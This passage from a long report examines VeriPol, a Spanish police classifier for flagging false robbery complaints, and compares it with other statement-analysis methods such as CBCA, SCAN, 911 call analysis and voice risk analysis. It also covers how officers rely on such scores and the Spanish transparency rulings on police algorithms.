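| Calls back only people whom he doubts and VeriPol flags (cross-checking) | 26 | 17 | 60% | 91% |

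Over-reliance gives good results in this example only because the example assumes the published accuracy. Suppose VeriPol caught 60% of false reports and wrongly flagged 30% of true ones, perhaps because officers were using it on pickpocketing. Officers who followed every flag would call back 60 people who had filed false reports and 270 victims. Their accuracy would fall to 69%, below that of the investigator who ignored the program.

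Under selective agreement, the investigator accepts the score only when it matches his own judgment, so he calls back the same people he would have if he had ignored it. However, high scores strengthen his existing suspicion of 43 of the people he calls back, 17 of whom are real victims.

Cross-checking gives the best precision, 60%, but that figure assumes that VeriPol's errors are unrelated to the investigator's. Both judgments are based on the same text, and a vague description of the robber may count as a sign of lying in both. If VeriPol flagged 30% of the honest complainants whom the investigator doubted, he would call back 54 of them instead of 17, and only a third of his callbacks would be about false reports.

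### Whether people can spot the mistakes

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested whether people improve on a program's judgments. They collected 1,640 accounts of plans for the coming week. Some writers described their own most important plan, and others pretended that a stranger's plan was theirs. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the accounts and tested it on the rest.

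They then recruited 586 people to judge accounts from the test set on a scale from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. One group worked without the classifier. The other two started from its estimate, which one group could change by any amount and the other by at most ten points.

| | Accuracy | Lies detected | True accounts believed |
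|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the classifier were no more accurate than people who never saw its estimate. Their verdicts matched the classifier's on 47% of the accounts, about as often as if they had ignored it. The ten-point limit preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, but only by taking most of the decision away from people, which is the opposite of what the Spanish police promised.

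Overruling lowered the share of truthful writers judged deceptive from 40% to 24%, because people accused fewer writers overall, not because they recognised who was telling the truth. They judged only 25% of the liars deceptive, so a writer they accused was hardly more likely to be lying than one they believed.

Letting people overrule the classifier showed no sign of improving accuracy in borderline cases. In the 180 accounts for which the classifier's estimate was within ten percentage points of 50%, the classifier alone was right 62% of the time, while the final judgments were right 55% of the time when people could overrule it. With so few accounts, the difference could be due to chance.

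The problem remains even when the tool is much more accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge statements about events such as operations and car accidents. Each statement came with a verdict and a confidence level, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had invented the verdicts, making them right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

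When the AI was accurate, the area under the curve (0.5 would be guessing) fell from 0.90 for its verdicts alone to 0.76 after people adjusted them. When the AI was inaccurate, the area rose from 0.54 to 0.57, a difference that could be chance. So people partly recognised the better tool but still made its verdicts worse.

Participants moved the accurate AI's lie verdicts an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but moved its truth verdicts only 3 points the other way. The more confident a lie verdict was, the further they moved from it, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because somebody who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle of the scale would also end up furthest from the most extreme verdicts. The area under the curve fell regardless of which explanation is correct.

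Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of work in many fields, which found that combining people with AI tends to help when people are better judges than the AI and to do harm when the AI is better.

These participants were not detectives, and police officers may make different mistakes. The volunteers believed too many liars, but the two officers who assessed VeriPol's training reports judged too many of the reports false. An investigator who thinks half of all complainants are lying may accept wrong flags that a volunteer would have rejected. But he can also check evidence outside the complaint, such as phone records. Officers can therefore catch some of VeriPol's errors, mostly through such checks rather than by rereading the complaint.

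### Whether people feel free to ignore an accusation

People rarely accuse others of lying based on their own judgment alone, but a lie detector changes this, according to *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each about somebody's weekend plans. Participants knew that half of the statements in the collection were lies. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus.

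A quarter of the judges had no algorithm, and another quarter always saw its prediction. The rest could request the prediction for £0.05, but half of them were then told it was unavailable and got their money back. The published figures imply the following rates.

| | Lies accused | True statements accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Prediction always shown | 37% | 24% | 56% |
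| Prediction available on request | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

About a third of the judges asked for the prediction when they had the choice. Of those who asked and received a prediction of "lie", 85% made the accusation, compared with 40% of the judges who saw such a prediction without asking. A greater willingness to accuse does not by itself explain this gap. When the prediction was unavailable, judges who had asked for it made the accusation 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not asked, a difference that could be due to chance.

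In this experiment, the judges who chose to use the algorithm were the ones who followed its accusations. Making a tool optional, as VeriPol was, may therefore protect complainants less than intended. Judges also accused truthful writers more often when the algorithm was optional than when there was no algorithm. They accused them more often than when it was always shown, too, although that difference could be due to chance.

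The comparison with police work is only approximate. A judge who pays for a prediction has a reason to use it, while officers could use VeriPol for free. The judges received a verdict of true or false, whereas VeriPol gave officers a percentage. Calling a complainant back is also a milder step than making an accusation, so officers may be more willing to take it.

### Advice that matches an officer's own view

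The police told the Valencia team that VeriPol could help officers overcome their biases. An unexpected score might make an investigator look again at details he had missed. The police also thought that officers with little experience of false reports would benefit most. The researchers found the second claim contradictory, because long experience may also strengthen biases, and veterans would then need the program most.

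An experiment with Dutch police gives some reason to doubt that officers use unexpected advice in this way. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen presented 124 officers with scenarios of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each, the officers chose between two places to intercept the fleeing offender, after a mock AI system recommended one. The recommendation sometimes fitted police experience, such as a spot near the motorway after the cash-machine robbery, and sometimes did not. Some officers also received a short explanation of it.

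In 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted a recommendation more when it agreed with their professional judgment, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but the link was weak. By the published estimate, an extra 0.4 points of trust would raise the odds of following it by about a tenth.

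Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not follow AI blindly, and that their discretion can correct some of its mistakes. But officers who follow the advice they already agree with are unlikely to correct an error that matches their own prejudice, or to accept correct advice that contradicts it. The study's scenarios did not involve lying and had no right answer, so they cannot show how this selective agreement affects accuracy. The findings still make it doubtful that VeriPol would have changed many sceptical officers' minds, even if its screen had shown which words produced the score.

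### How a wrong flag can produce its own confirmation

A score can strengthen an officer's suspicion, as in this hypothetical case. A man in a motorcycle helmet grabs a woman's phone from behind and escapes. She reports this accurately to the police, and VeriPol gives her complaint a score of 80%. The investigator takes the score to mean she is probably lying and calls her back.

The officer asks about the robber's face, height and accent, and the woman keeps saying she doesn't know. Because he expects a lie, her answers sound evasive to him. He tells her that a computer program rated her story as doubtful and asks whether she wants to correct anything before the matter goes further. She has already missed a morning's work and doesn't expect to see the phone again, so she signs a statement that there was no robbery.

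The police close the complaint as false, and the investigator remembers it as a case that VeriPol got right. If the complainant had insisted that the robbery was real, her case would have gone unsolved like thousands of others, and nobody would have counted VeriPol's flag as an error.

Confessions can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is across a whole set of cases. Suppose investigators call back 100 flagged complainants, of whom 28 are lying, as the published error rates imply at the official base rate. If 80% of the liars and 5% of the honest complainants say they lied (both figures are assumptions), the police will record 26 false reports, about four of them from real victims. The other 74 cases will remain unresolved. The investigators will see 26 apparent successes and no proven mistakes, although 72 of the 100 flags were wrong.

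After this experience, officers would trust VeriPol more and perhaps press harder next time. The police told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that complainants very often confess when an officer questions them again. Most of those complainants may really have lied, but a high confession rate, like the success ratio in the 2017 trial, doesn't measure how many honest people officers questioned or how many of them falsely confessed.

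The error could also affect the software. If the developers added the woman's complaint to the training data as "false", the words "behind" and "helmet" would become slightly stronger signs of lying, and the next victim of a similar robbery would get a higher score. This probably changed VeriPol little, because the police stopped updating it after the first year, though the effect on officers' trust does not depend on updates. Nobody has published whether the reports added in that year included complaints that VeriPol had already flagged.

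The courses on polite questioning should have made such cases rarer. A polite call takes a few minutes of a victim's time, but if the investigator treats the percentage as evidence against her, the call can end the investigation of a real crime and leave on file her false admission that she lied. The claim that a second interview does little harm therefore depends on how officers conduct it, which the police did not monitor.

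### Measuring reliance

Martínez Garay and her colleagues argue that the police should have tracked how much the score influenced officers. The simplest method would be to have investigators record how likely they think a complaint is to be false, both before and after they see the score. The difference between the two estimates would show how much they relied on it. It would also distinguish investigators who ignore the score, and so never change their estimates, from those who change them only when the score supports their first impression.

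To find out whether relying on VeriPol helped, the police would need cases in which the investigator initially disagreed with it and later evidence, such as phone records, showed which was right. If investigators switched to VeriPol's view in 60% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, they would be distinguishing its good advice from its bad. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the officers' final decisions would give complainants very little protection from the program's mistakes.

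## Other methods for scoring statements and how they fared in tests

Authorities elsewhere were judging statements by their form before Spain's police did. Courts, detectives and benefit offices have used checklists and voice software to do this, and researchers have tested some of these methods more thoroughly than anyone has tested VeriPol. One method works moderately well, but the others did badly once they were checked by people who did not already know which statements were true.

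### Criteria-based content analysis

Criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) is a list of 19 features that a psychologist looks for in the transcript of an interview. They include the amount of detail, unusual or superfluous details, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting something. Each feature found counts in favour of the account being true.

The method comes from German trials for child sexual abuse. In 1954 Germany's highest criminal court ruled that judges could call psychologists or psychiatrists to assess whether a child's statement was credible. Several of these experts drew up their own criteria, which Günter Köhnken and Max Steller combined into a single list in the 1980s. Experts are supposed to use the list only as part of a longer procedure called Statement Validity Assessment, which begins with an interview to get a full account and ends with a check for other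 things that affect the witness's credibility.

Courts in Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and several American states accept such assessments as evidence, according to Amado, Arce and Fariña, and Spanish courts use them extensively. *Is it true?* (2021) describes their use by investigators and courts in South Korea.

CBCA differs from VeriPol in two ways that favour the witness. First, the psychologist analyses the witness's own words, whereas VeriPol analysed an officer's summary. Second, the psychologist is not supposed to treat a missing feature as a sign of lying, because a truthful person may be young or bad at telling stories. VeriPol's model gives a higher falsehood score to a complainant who cannot describe the robber than to one who can.

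In 2011 Akehurst and colleagues published one of the more careful tests, using sexual abuse allegations that children had made to police in central England. Of 176 cases, they kept only the 31 in which they could be reasonably sure of the truth. An allegation counted as true only if it had at least three kinds of support, including medical evidence, a video or an independent witness. It counted as invented only if there was evidence that the offence could not have happened in the way or at the time the child described, so a retraction alone was not enough.

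Two psychologists scored all 31 transcripts without knowing which accounts were invented, then gave their own verdicts. Their results below use the same terms as VeriPol's, with an invented account as the "positive" class.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CBCA score (same result for both) | 68% | 70% | 33% |
| First psychologist's verdict | 84% | 60% | 5% |
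| Second psychologist's verdict | 81% | 80% | 19% |

The 68% is probably too high, because the researchers fitted the cut-off to the same 31 statements. The psychologists' verdicts were better than the totals, so they evidently noticed something that the totals didn't include. But they disagreed about seven of the 31 children, and with only ten invented accounts, a single case changes the sensitivity by ten percentage points. If one allegation in ten were invented, about 58% of the accounts the first psychologist judged invented would actually be invented, but only 32% of those the second did.

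Meta-analyses have found similar results. The 2016 meta-analysis *Validity of content-based techniques to distinguish true and fabricated statements*, which Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues corrected in 2019 because they had entered one study twice, covered 56 studies of CBCA and a related method. The average Hedges' g was 1.03, which converts to an accuracy of about 70%. Unpublished studies had larger effects than published ones, the opposite of what one would expect if journals had been rejecting weak results. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues still re-analysed 71 studies with corrections for bias, because simulations had shown that a meta-analysis of biased data can find an effect where none exists.

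*A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) included only methodologically sound field studies and found that the individual criteria had much larger effects than most cues to deception. But the effects varied with the proportion of true accounts in a study, so they depend partly on how researchers selected their cases.

The labels are the weak point here, as they are for VeriPol. Reviewers found 36 field studies of CBCA and rejected 22 because the truth of the cases was too uncertain or because of other flaws. In several studies, the forensic experts who had assessed the statement also decided whether it was true, often using the criteria being tested, so high accuracy in those studies shows only that the experts were consistent.

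In Spanish courts, 93.3% of cases ended in conviction when an expert's report supported the witness, according to Amado and colleagues. These verdicts cannot confirm that the reports were right, because the judges had read the reports and could have been influenced by them.

A child's age also affects the score. Lamb and colleagues examined 98 allegations in Israel in 1997 and found that older children's accounts met more criteria (a correlation of 0.40), although their allegations were no more plausible on the other evidence. A truthful six-year-old can therefore score lower than a truthful twelve-year-old. A psychologist who knows the child's age can allow for this, but VeriPol could not.

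### SCAN

In Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN), police ask a person to write down everything they did during the period of the crime, and an analyst searches the handwritten statement for signs of truth or deception. According to the Canadian police magazine Blue Line, Avinoam Sapir, a former Israeli polygraph examiner, developed the technique. The magazine cites researchers' estimate that police worldwide use SCAN more than any other method of detecting lies.

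In SCAN, a direct denial of the allegation counts as a sign of truth, and telling the story out of chronological order counts as a sign of deception. CBCA contradicts SCAN on chronology. It counts an account that jumps about in time as a sign of truth, because people who are remembering an event rarely tell it in order.

SCAN has no well-defined list of criteria and no standard way of scoring them, as *SCAN is largely driven by 12 criteria* points out. To find out which criteria turn up in statements, the study therefore examined 82 sexual abuse cases in which Dutch police had applied SCAN.

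In *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* (2016), Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues asked 117 people to write one true and one invented statement about a recent unpleasant event. They scored the statements on 11 SCAN criteria but could not tell the true from the invented. Because everyone wrote both kinds, differences in education or writing style between liars and truthful people cannot explain the failure. However, the volunteers faced no consequences for being caught, so a suspect in a real case might write differently.

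*SCAN as an investigative tool* (2016) compared three groups of raters with different levels of experience and found that SCAN lacked validity, so poor training is not a good explanation for its failures either. In a second experiment, raters agreed very little on which criteria a statement contained, which may explain the lack of validity. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same statement, regardless of whether the criteria meant anything.

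The doctoral thesis *Catching liars by listening carefully* describes the experience of several police regions with SCAN as overwhelmingly positive, but concludes that the method is unsuitable in its present form. One plausible explanation for the positive experience is that SCAN makes detectives read statements slowly. A detective who notices an hour missing from the account and asks about it sometimes gets an admission, and then credits SCAN. The same may be true of the officers who praised VeriPol after its 2017 trial.

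SCAN is still used despite the failed tests. *SCANning for truth* (Goormans, Mergaerts and Vandeviver, 2024), a study of scholars' and practitioners' views of the technique, notes that agencies around the world train their staff in it.

### Emergency calls in the United States

Some American police officers and prosecutors believe they can identify a killer by how he reports the death. Adams and Harpster (2008) introduced this method to police readers in the FBI's bulletin with *Nine-One-One Homicide Calls and Statement Analysis*, which compared 100 emergency calls about homicides. In these calls, 67% of innocent callers asked for help for the victim, compared with 34% of guilty callers, who also tended to give rambling and confusing information.

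The method grew out of Tracy Harpster's thesis, which identified 16 such indicators, according to UC Law Review's *911 Call Analysis* (2025). The guilty half of the sample included callers who had confessed, while callers in the innocent half had never been suspects or had been eliminated during the investigation. Police suspicion therefore partly determined which callers counted as innocent, much as it partly determined which of VeriPol's reports counted as false.

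Even if the 2008 percentages were right, they would be dangerous to use on one caller. Guilty callers failed to ask for help twice as often as innocent callers (66% against 33%). If half the callers in a sample are guilty, a caller who doesn't ask for help has a two-in-three chance of being guilty. If, for illustration, only one caller in 20 were guilty, that chance would be about one in ten. An innocent caller who can see that the victim is dead may also have no reason to ask for an ambulance.

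Extraneous information in a call seemed a far stronger indicator than this. It correlated with deception at 0.81 and predicted it correctly 91% of the time. Markey (2022) points out that this would be the largest effect ever found for a deceptive behaviour and among the largest in the social sciences. He suggests that the coders may have known which callers were guilty. Someone who knows that a caller killed his wife will easily hear an irrelevant remark as suspicious. Psychologists using CBCA, by contrast, count superfluous details as a sign of truth.

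Two later teams, Cromer and colleagues in 2019 and Miller and colleagues in 2021, had several judges code calls without knowing who was guilty. Markey reports that only two of their 22 attempts to replicate the earlier findings succeeded. Chance alone would produce about one success at the usual 5% significance level. The Innocence Project's *This Police Method Is Used to Infer Guilt From 911 Calls* counts at least eight scientific studies that tried to replicate or test the method, and also describes repeated failures to replicate the findings.

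Defenders of the method object that critics have exaggerated the number of full studies, and that those studies differ too much from the original study to refute it. Such differences could explain a failed replication, but an indicator is of little use to a detective with a new call if it disappears when judges do not know the answer or when the calls come from another collection.

Harpster and Adams's 2021 book adds a second set of 100 calls, but the analysis of those calls seems to be unpublished, according to McGill University. McGill also notes that the original work cannot show how the indicators apply to callers who are autistic, have a speech impediment or speak English as a second language.

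Police and prosecutors went on using the method. One of the original researchers told a ProPublica journalist that the findings were not ready for use in real cases. ProPublica found prosecutors who knew the method was unscientific and still promoted it or used it in court to win convictions. In August 2025, Nguyen and Sherry wrote in *Examining the use of 911 Call Analysis as evidence in criminal proceedings* that investigators still routinely used a checklist of this kind, the 911 COPS Scale, and that call analysis had contributed to wrongful convictions.

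### Voice risk analysis of British benefit claimants

The British government tested voice risk analysis on a large scale before deciding whether to adopt it, which Spain's police did not do with VeriPol. The method combined a scripted telephone interview with software from the Israeli company Nemesysco that was supposed to detect stress in a person's voice. Local councils tried it on people claiming housing benefit and help with council tax, starting in 2007.

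Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010), in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, describe a typical call. The council employee first asked for uncontroversial facts, such as the claimant's name and address, so that the software could establish the claimant's normal pitch and tone. The employee then read out questions about income, savings and household. If the software detected a risk that an answer was untruthful, a message flashed on the screen and the employee heard a beep, but the script did not allow the employee to challenge the answer or ask a follow-up question.

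At the end, the employee put the claimant on hold and chose a rating, considering the beeps, any nervous laughter or stalling, and their own experience. Councils fast-tracked low-risk claims and asked high-risk claimants for documents or another interview. They usually left out complicated claims and vulnerable people, including elderly claimants and those who had declared a learning disability or mental health problem, so the trials excluded many of the people most likely to sound unusual.

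The trials cost £2.16 million, and the evaluation included 45,000 calls, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. Only five of 23 pilots counted as successes. The blog Ministry of Truth, in *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, quotes the official evaluation in more detail:

| Stage at which councils used it | Trials | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | Neither |
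|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changes of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

In these trials, unlike VeriPol's, councils also checked a random sample of just under 10% of the low-risk claimants to find out what the method missed. The blog's author obtained the underlying data through an information request. Of the high-risk claimants whom councils investigated, 51% had been overpaid, compared with about 22% of the low-risk claimants in the sample. (The blog calls the first figure "sensitivity", but it is precision.) Precision varied between places, from below 15% in the worst trial to above 90% in the best.

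In the second phase, councils investigated 1,634 high-risk claimants but never followed up another 1,390, many of them because staff thought they were obviously genuine. A high-risk rating appeared to more than double the chance of finding an overpayment. But if none of the 1,390 who were not followed up had been overpaid, the share of high-risk claimants with an overpayment would fall to about 28%, only slightly above the 22% for people rated low-risk.

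These figures do not all come from the same phase, but they allow a rough estimate of the error rates. If the 45,000 calls produced about 3,000 high-risk ratings, about 42,000 claimants were rated low-risk, and about 9,200 of them had been overpaid. The method would have caught between 8% and 14% of overpaid claimants and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of the rest. An overpayment may result from an honest mistake, so even a correct flag did not prove that the claimant had lied.

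These trials do not show whether the software contributed anything. The official evaluation did not examine the technology separately from the script and the training. Staff told Adams and colleagues that the telephone conversation and the script did most to bring out important information, and that background noise could set off the beeps. A council could have cheaply tested whether the software helped by playing random beeps to half of its employees.

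Two Swedish phoneticians, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, argued in 2007 that the software had no scientific basis. The publisher withdrew their article from its website after Nemesysco's founder complained. The Department for Work and Pensions reached its own decision in 2010. It explained briefly in *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) that it "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment".

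Southwark council in London still went on to use voice risk analysis on people claiming council tax discounts, and said it had caught nearly 4,000 fraudsters and saved £1.4 million in four months. Ministry of Truth shows why such claims deserve caution. Harrow, the first council to try the method, claimed savings of £420,000 in 2008 by assuming that 132 people who refused the voice test and 500 who reported a change in their circumstances would all have cheated. By March 2009 the council put the figure at £110,000. The test may have deterred some of those people from cheating, but that would not show that it could detect lies.

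### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that slides and earlier statements about the Pentagon's plans described artificial intelligence tools for estimating trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. The tools were in preparation as of July 2026. Security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised the plans, saying that scanning speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing.

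The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, then said that its current work on modernising the polygraph did not involve voice analysis, reading of facial expressions, generative AI or large language models. It left open whether it would use them later. The agency also did not address the other models in the slides, which researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. Those models are the most similar to VeriPol, and their status is unclear.

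Private firms also sell statement analysis. In *Forensic Statement Analysis & Credibility Assessment*, the Centre for Forensic Neuroscience, a consultancy, offers to examine complaints, witness evidence and interview transcripts for legal and insurance purposes, using CBCA among other methods. It says that it does not decide whether someone is telling the truth. That limit is sensible, but clients will probably want to use the assessment to decide that themselves, and an insurer does not have to conduct the careful interview for which the CBCA criteria were designed.

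### The methods compared

The error rates below are not directly comparable, because the tests used different kinds of statement and different standards of truth.

| Method | Input | Source of labels | Independent test | Error rates | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPol | Police officer's written report | Closed cases and one officer's judgment | None published | Developers' test: 9.7% of true reports flagged, 7.3% of false ones missed | Spanish police stopped using it in October 2024 |
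| CBCA | Transcript of an interview | In the English study, several kinds of evidence, some independent of the statement | Field studies of varying quality | English study, two psychologists: 5% and 19% of true accounts rejected, 40% and 20% of invented ones believed | Courts in several countries accept it |
| SCAN | Handwritten statement | In the 2016 experiment, writers produced one true and one invented account | Failed | Criteria did not separate true from invented accounts | Police agencies still trained staff in it in 2024 |
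| Emergency-call analysis | Call reporting a death | Outcome of the investigation, including confessions | 2 of 22 replication analyses succeeded | No dependable figures | Still in use in the United States in 2025 |
| Voice risk analysis | Voice in a scripted phone call | Checks on the benefit claim | 23 government trials, 5 with strong positive results | 49% of investigated high-risk claimants not overpaid; 22% of sampled low-risk claimants overpaid | Government rejected it in 2010; at least one council used it afterwards |

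## What outsiders could check, and what the law requires

Nobody outside the police and the development team has published a test of VeriPol. To test it, outsiders would have needed records that the police either did not share or never created. An audit of a false-report classifier (an examination by people who neither built the tool nor run it) needs five kinds of record.

| Record | What auditors could check with it | What outsiders had for VeriPol |
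|---|---|---|
| The model, in every version used | How each word affects a score | Weights for the 2018 version, in English translation; nothing for the version retrained in the first year of use |
| The labelled reports, with the grounds for each label | Accuracy, leakage and errors in the labels | Nothing |
| Logs of scores and of what officers did next | How often the program flagged a report and how much officers relied on it | Totals of complaints processed, for some periods |
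| Outcomes for flagged and unflagged reports | Precision and sensitivity in police work | Yearly totals of false reports, with no link to scores |
| Results by nationality, language, age and education | Whether some groups suffer more wrong flags | Nothing |

The model was the best documented of these, but only in its 2018 version. Anyone trying to work out why a 2020 complaint scored 80% would have to use the 2018 weights, which the police had probably replaced by then.

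Logs and outcomes are useful only if auditors can match them case by case. The police could not match them for VeriPol, so an auditor with full access to their totals still couldn't have calculated its precision.

The police had apparently not checked for differences between groups. When Martínez Garay and her colleagues asked whether the 1,122 training reports represented different ages, backgrounds, regions and languages, staff said the reports should be representative but did not explain why.

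Privacy is a good reason to withhold the text of complaints, but most of these checks don't require the text. Each year the police could have published the number of complaints by flag (yes or no), outcome (false, true or unresolved) and complainant (Spanish or foreign). Outsiders could have used those twelve numbers to calculate the share of complaints flagged, the share of flagged complaints that the police confirmed were false, and whether the program flagged foreigners more often.

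An audit may still be possible if the police kept the complaints and the last version of the program. They could recover the missing scores by running the old complaints through it again, because the same text always gets the same score. This would not show what officers did after seeing the scores.

### The Valencia study as an audit

The fullest outside review is by Martínez Garay and nine colleagues, specialists in law, statistics and mathematics at two universities in Valencia. They examined VeriPol along with VioGén, the police tool for victims of gender violence, and RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. A human rights organisation helped pay for the work, chose the three tools from a longer list and decided which aspects to examine. The study does not name the organisation, but *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial en el sistema de justicia penal*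 (Varona, 2024), an editorial in a Spanish law journal, identifies it as Amnesty International.

A client with a known position could influence such a study. The researchers state that the views are their own, and an addendum containing comments on their draft and their replies somewhat supports this. One comment dismissed the Catalan government's openness about RisCanvi as a very relative advantage, but the researchers disagreed and kept their praise for it.

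Catalonia lets anyone download anonymised data on released prisoners, and it commissioned an outside audit of RisCanvi, published in 2024. Using samples of about 2,500 and 1,100 prisoners, the Valencia team could check whether RisCanvi treated foreigners more harshly than Spaniards. The team found no sign of this for violent reoffending, but found unduly severe ratings for some prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very little money.

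The team could not attempt anything similar for VeriPol. It had the developers' two publications, press reports, the opinions of three officers, one meeting with police headquarters staff, and some charts and figures that the police sent by email. It received a chart of the differences between provinces, but not the numbers behind it.

*Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024, English edition) does not cover VeriPol's last two years, because the researchers finished in November 2022. They attribute the late publication to technical and personal reasons. They also did not assess whether the tools comply with the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time.

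They found VeriPol the most opaque of the three tools and admitted that many of their conclusions about it were conjecture. They suspected bias but had no data to test for it. Their study is therefore strong evidence of VeriPol's secrecy and lack of monitoring, but weak evidence about its error rates. The study's most useful contribution was obtaining the yearly police figures, which cast doubt on the official claims of success.

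Interior Ministry officials argued that peer-reviewed articles about VioGén already provided outside scrutiny. The team replied that the quality of an article is separate from the transparency of a tool that police and courts use. The same applies to VeriPol, because the reviewers of the 2018 paper could judge the method it described but not how the program performed on complaints four years later.

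Varona makes a fair point that police searches and court decisions aren't very transparent either, and he argues that nobody should demand openness from artificial intelligence that they don't demand from people. But he still wants the data behind publicly used tools to be open to scrutiny. Asking more of a program is also practical, because it can score 10,000 old complaints in an afternoon, whereas testing 10,000 decisions by detectives would take years.

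### Civio's requests for information

In February 2023 Civio asked the Interior Ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications, its use cases and any other document explaining how it worked. It also asked who had developed the program and whether there was a contract.

The ministry refused the request in March. It argued that the documents were not "public information" in the legal sense, which made the request abusive, and that releasing them would harm the prevention and investigation of crime. In June it added that VeriPol made no decisions and only supported the officer who did.

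The Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno rejected these arguments on 31 October 2023. Spanish law defines public information as anything that a public body holds and has produced or acquired in the course of its work. The ministry had called VeriPol a police tool for investigating crime, so documents about it qualified. The ministry had also implied that it held such documents by claiming that their release would do harm. The law requires a detailed justification for that claim, and the ministry had asserted the harm without giving one.

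The council also held that people need to know how such programs work even if an official makes the final decision. Otherwise they cannot hold the authorities to account for poor, arbitrary or discriminatory results.

The ministry could have made a better case for withholding information by citing a specific harm, since VeriPol's developers had warned that liars might learn from the patterns in the model. But the model's weights had already been published, and this risk could not justify withholding the developer's name or a contract number.

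The council gave the ministry ten working days to hand over the information. Civio received only links to press releases about VeriPol's launch and award, although the council had already described two such releases in its ruling. The ministry may have had little else, since the developers had provided the program for free. If so, the police were using a program without having their own technical documentation for it.

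The usage figures that Civio requested in December 2024 would have helped an audit more. The ministry refused to provide them, so Civio complained to the council again, and the case was still pending in March 2025.

The Eticas association had made a similar request about VioGén, asking the same ministry for the technical specification, anonymised data and an audit. The Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno (2023) partly upheld its complaint that August.

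### The BOSCO judgment

Civio won a more important case in 2025, about a program called BOSCO. *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* explains that the Spanish government uses BOSCO to decide whether an applicant is a "vulnerable consumer" who qualifies for a discount on electricity. On 11 September, the Tribunal Supremo (2025) upheld Civio's appeal and ruled that the government had to provide BOSCO's source code.

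The Tribunal Supremo treated access to public information as an enforceable constitutional right. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), an article in a Spanish legal journal, interprets the judgment as rejecting two traditional excuses for secrecy, intellectual property and national security. The article argues that public algorithms should be as open as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance.

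The judgment would make it harder for a ministry to keep a successor to VeriPol secret, but a court might still give more weight to secrecy in a criminal investigation than in an application for cheaper electricity.

Auditors would also learn less from VeriPol's source code than from BOSCO's. BOSCO applies conditions set by law, so a lawyer and a programmer can find mistakes by comparing its code with the law. VeriPol uses words such as "lawyer" as evidence, and no law specifies how often truthful people use them. Auditors can find a trained classifier's errors only by running it on reports whose truth is known, so they need the labelled reports and the outcomes as well as the code.

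Court action was also too slow to help. The transparency council ruled on Civio's BOSCO complaint in February 2019. Civio then lost in two courts before winning in the third, a process that took more than six and a half years, longer than VeriPol was in use.

### Why the ministry dropped VeriPol

The ministry told Civio that the police had stopped using VeriPol because it lacked validity in judicial proceedings. Taken literally, this means a court would not accept a VeriPol score as evidence that someone had lied. That is very probably true, but it was just as true in 2018. It had never mattered, because the police recorded a report as false only after the complainant admitted it was false, and a prosecutor would have relied on that admission.

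Evidence and investigative leads have to meet different standards. A prosecutor who presented a score in court would have to show how often the program was wrong about similar complaints, which nobody knew. Even if the published error rates held, most flags would be wrong at the official base rate, so a flag would not prove guilt. A flag could still be a good lead, because flagged reports would be false much more often than unflagged ones. Police similarly follow up anonymous tips without expecting a court to convict on them.

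The stated reason also fits poorly with the ministry's position in 2023, when it defended VeriPol as mere support for an officer's decision. A tool used that way only has to be accurate enough to justify a second interview, even if it isn't valid in court. The ministry did not say whether VeriPol was that accurate.

Officials may instead have meant that there were few proceedings left in which VeriPol could help, because courts now rarely punish people who invent a robbery by strangers. They may have feared that defence lawyers would challenge admissions obtained after a high score, although Martínez Garay and her colleagues knew of no court case about a VeriPol result. Or they may have used "validity" loosely, to admit that nobody could vouch for a program that had not been updated for years. The ministry's brief explanation is compatible with all of these.

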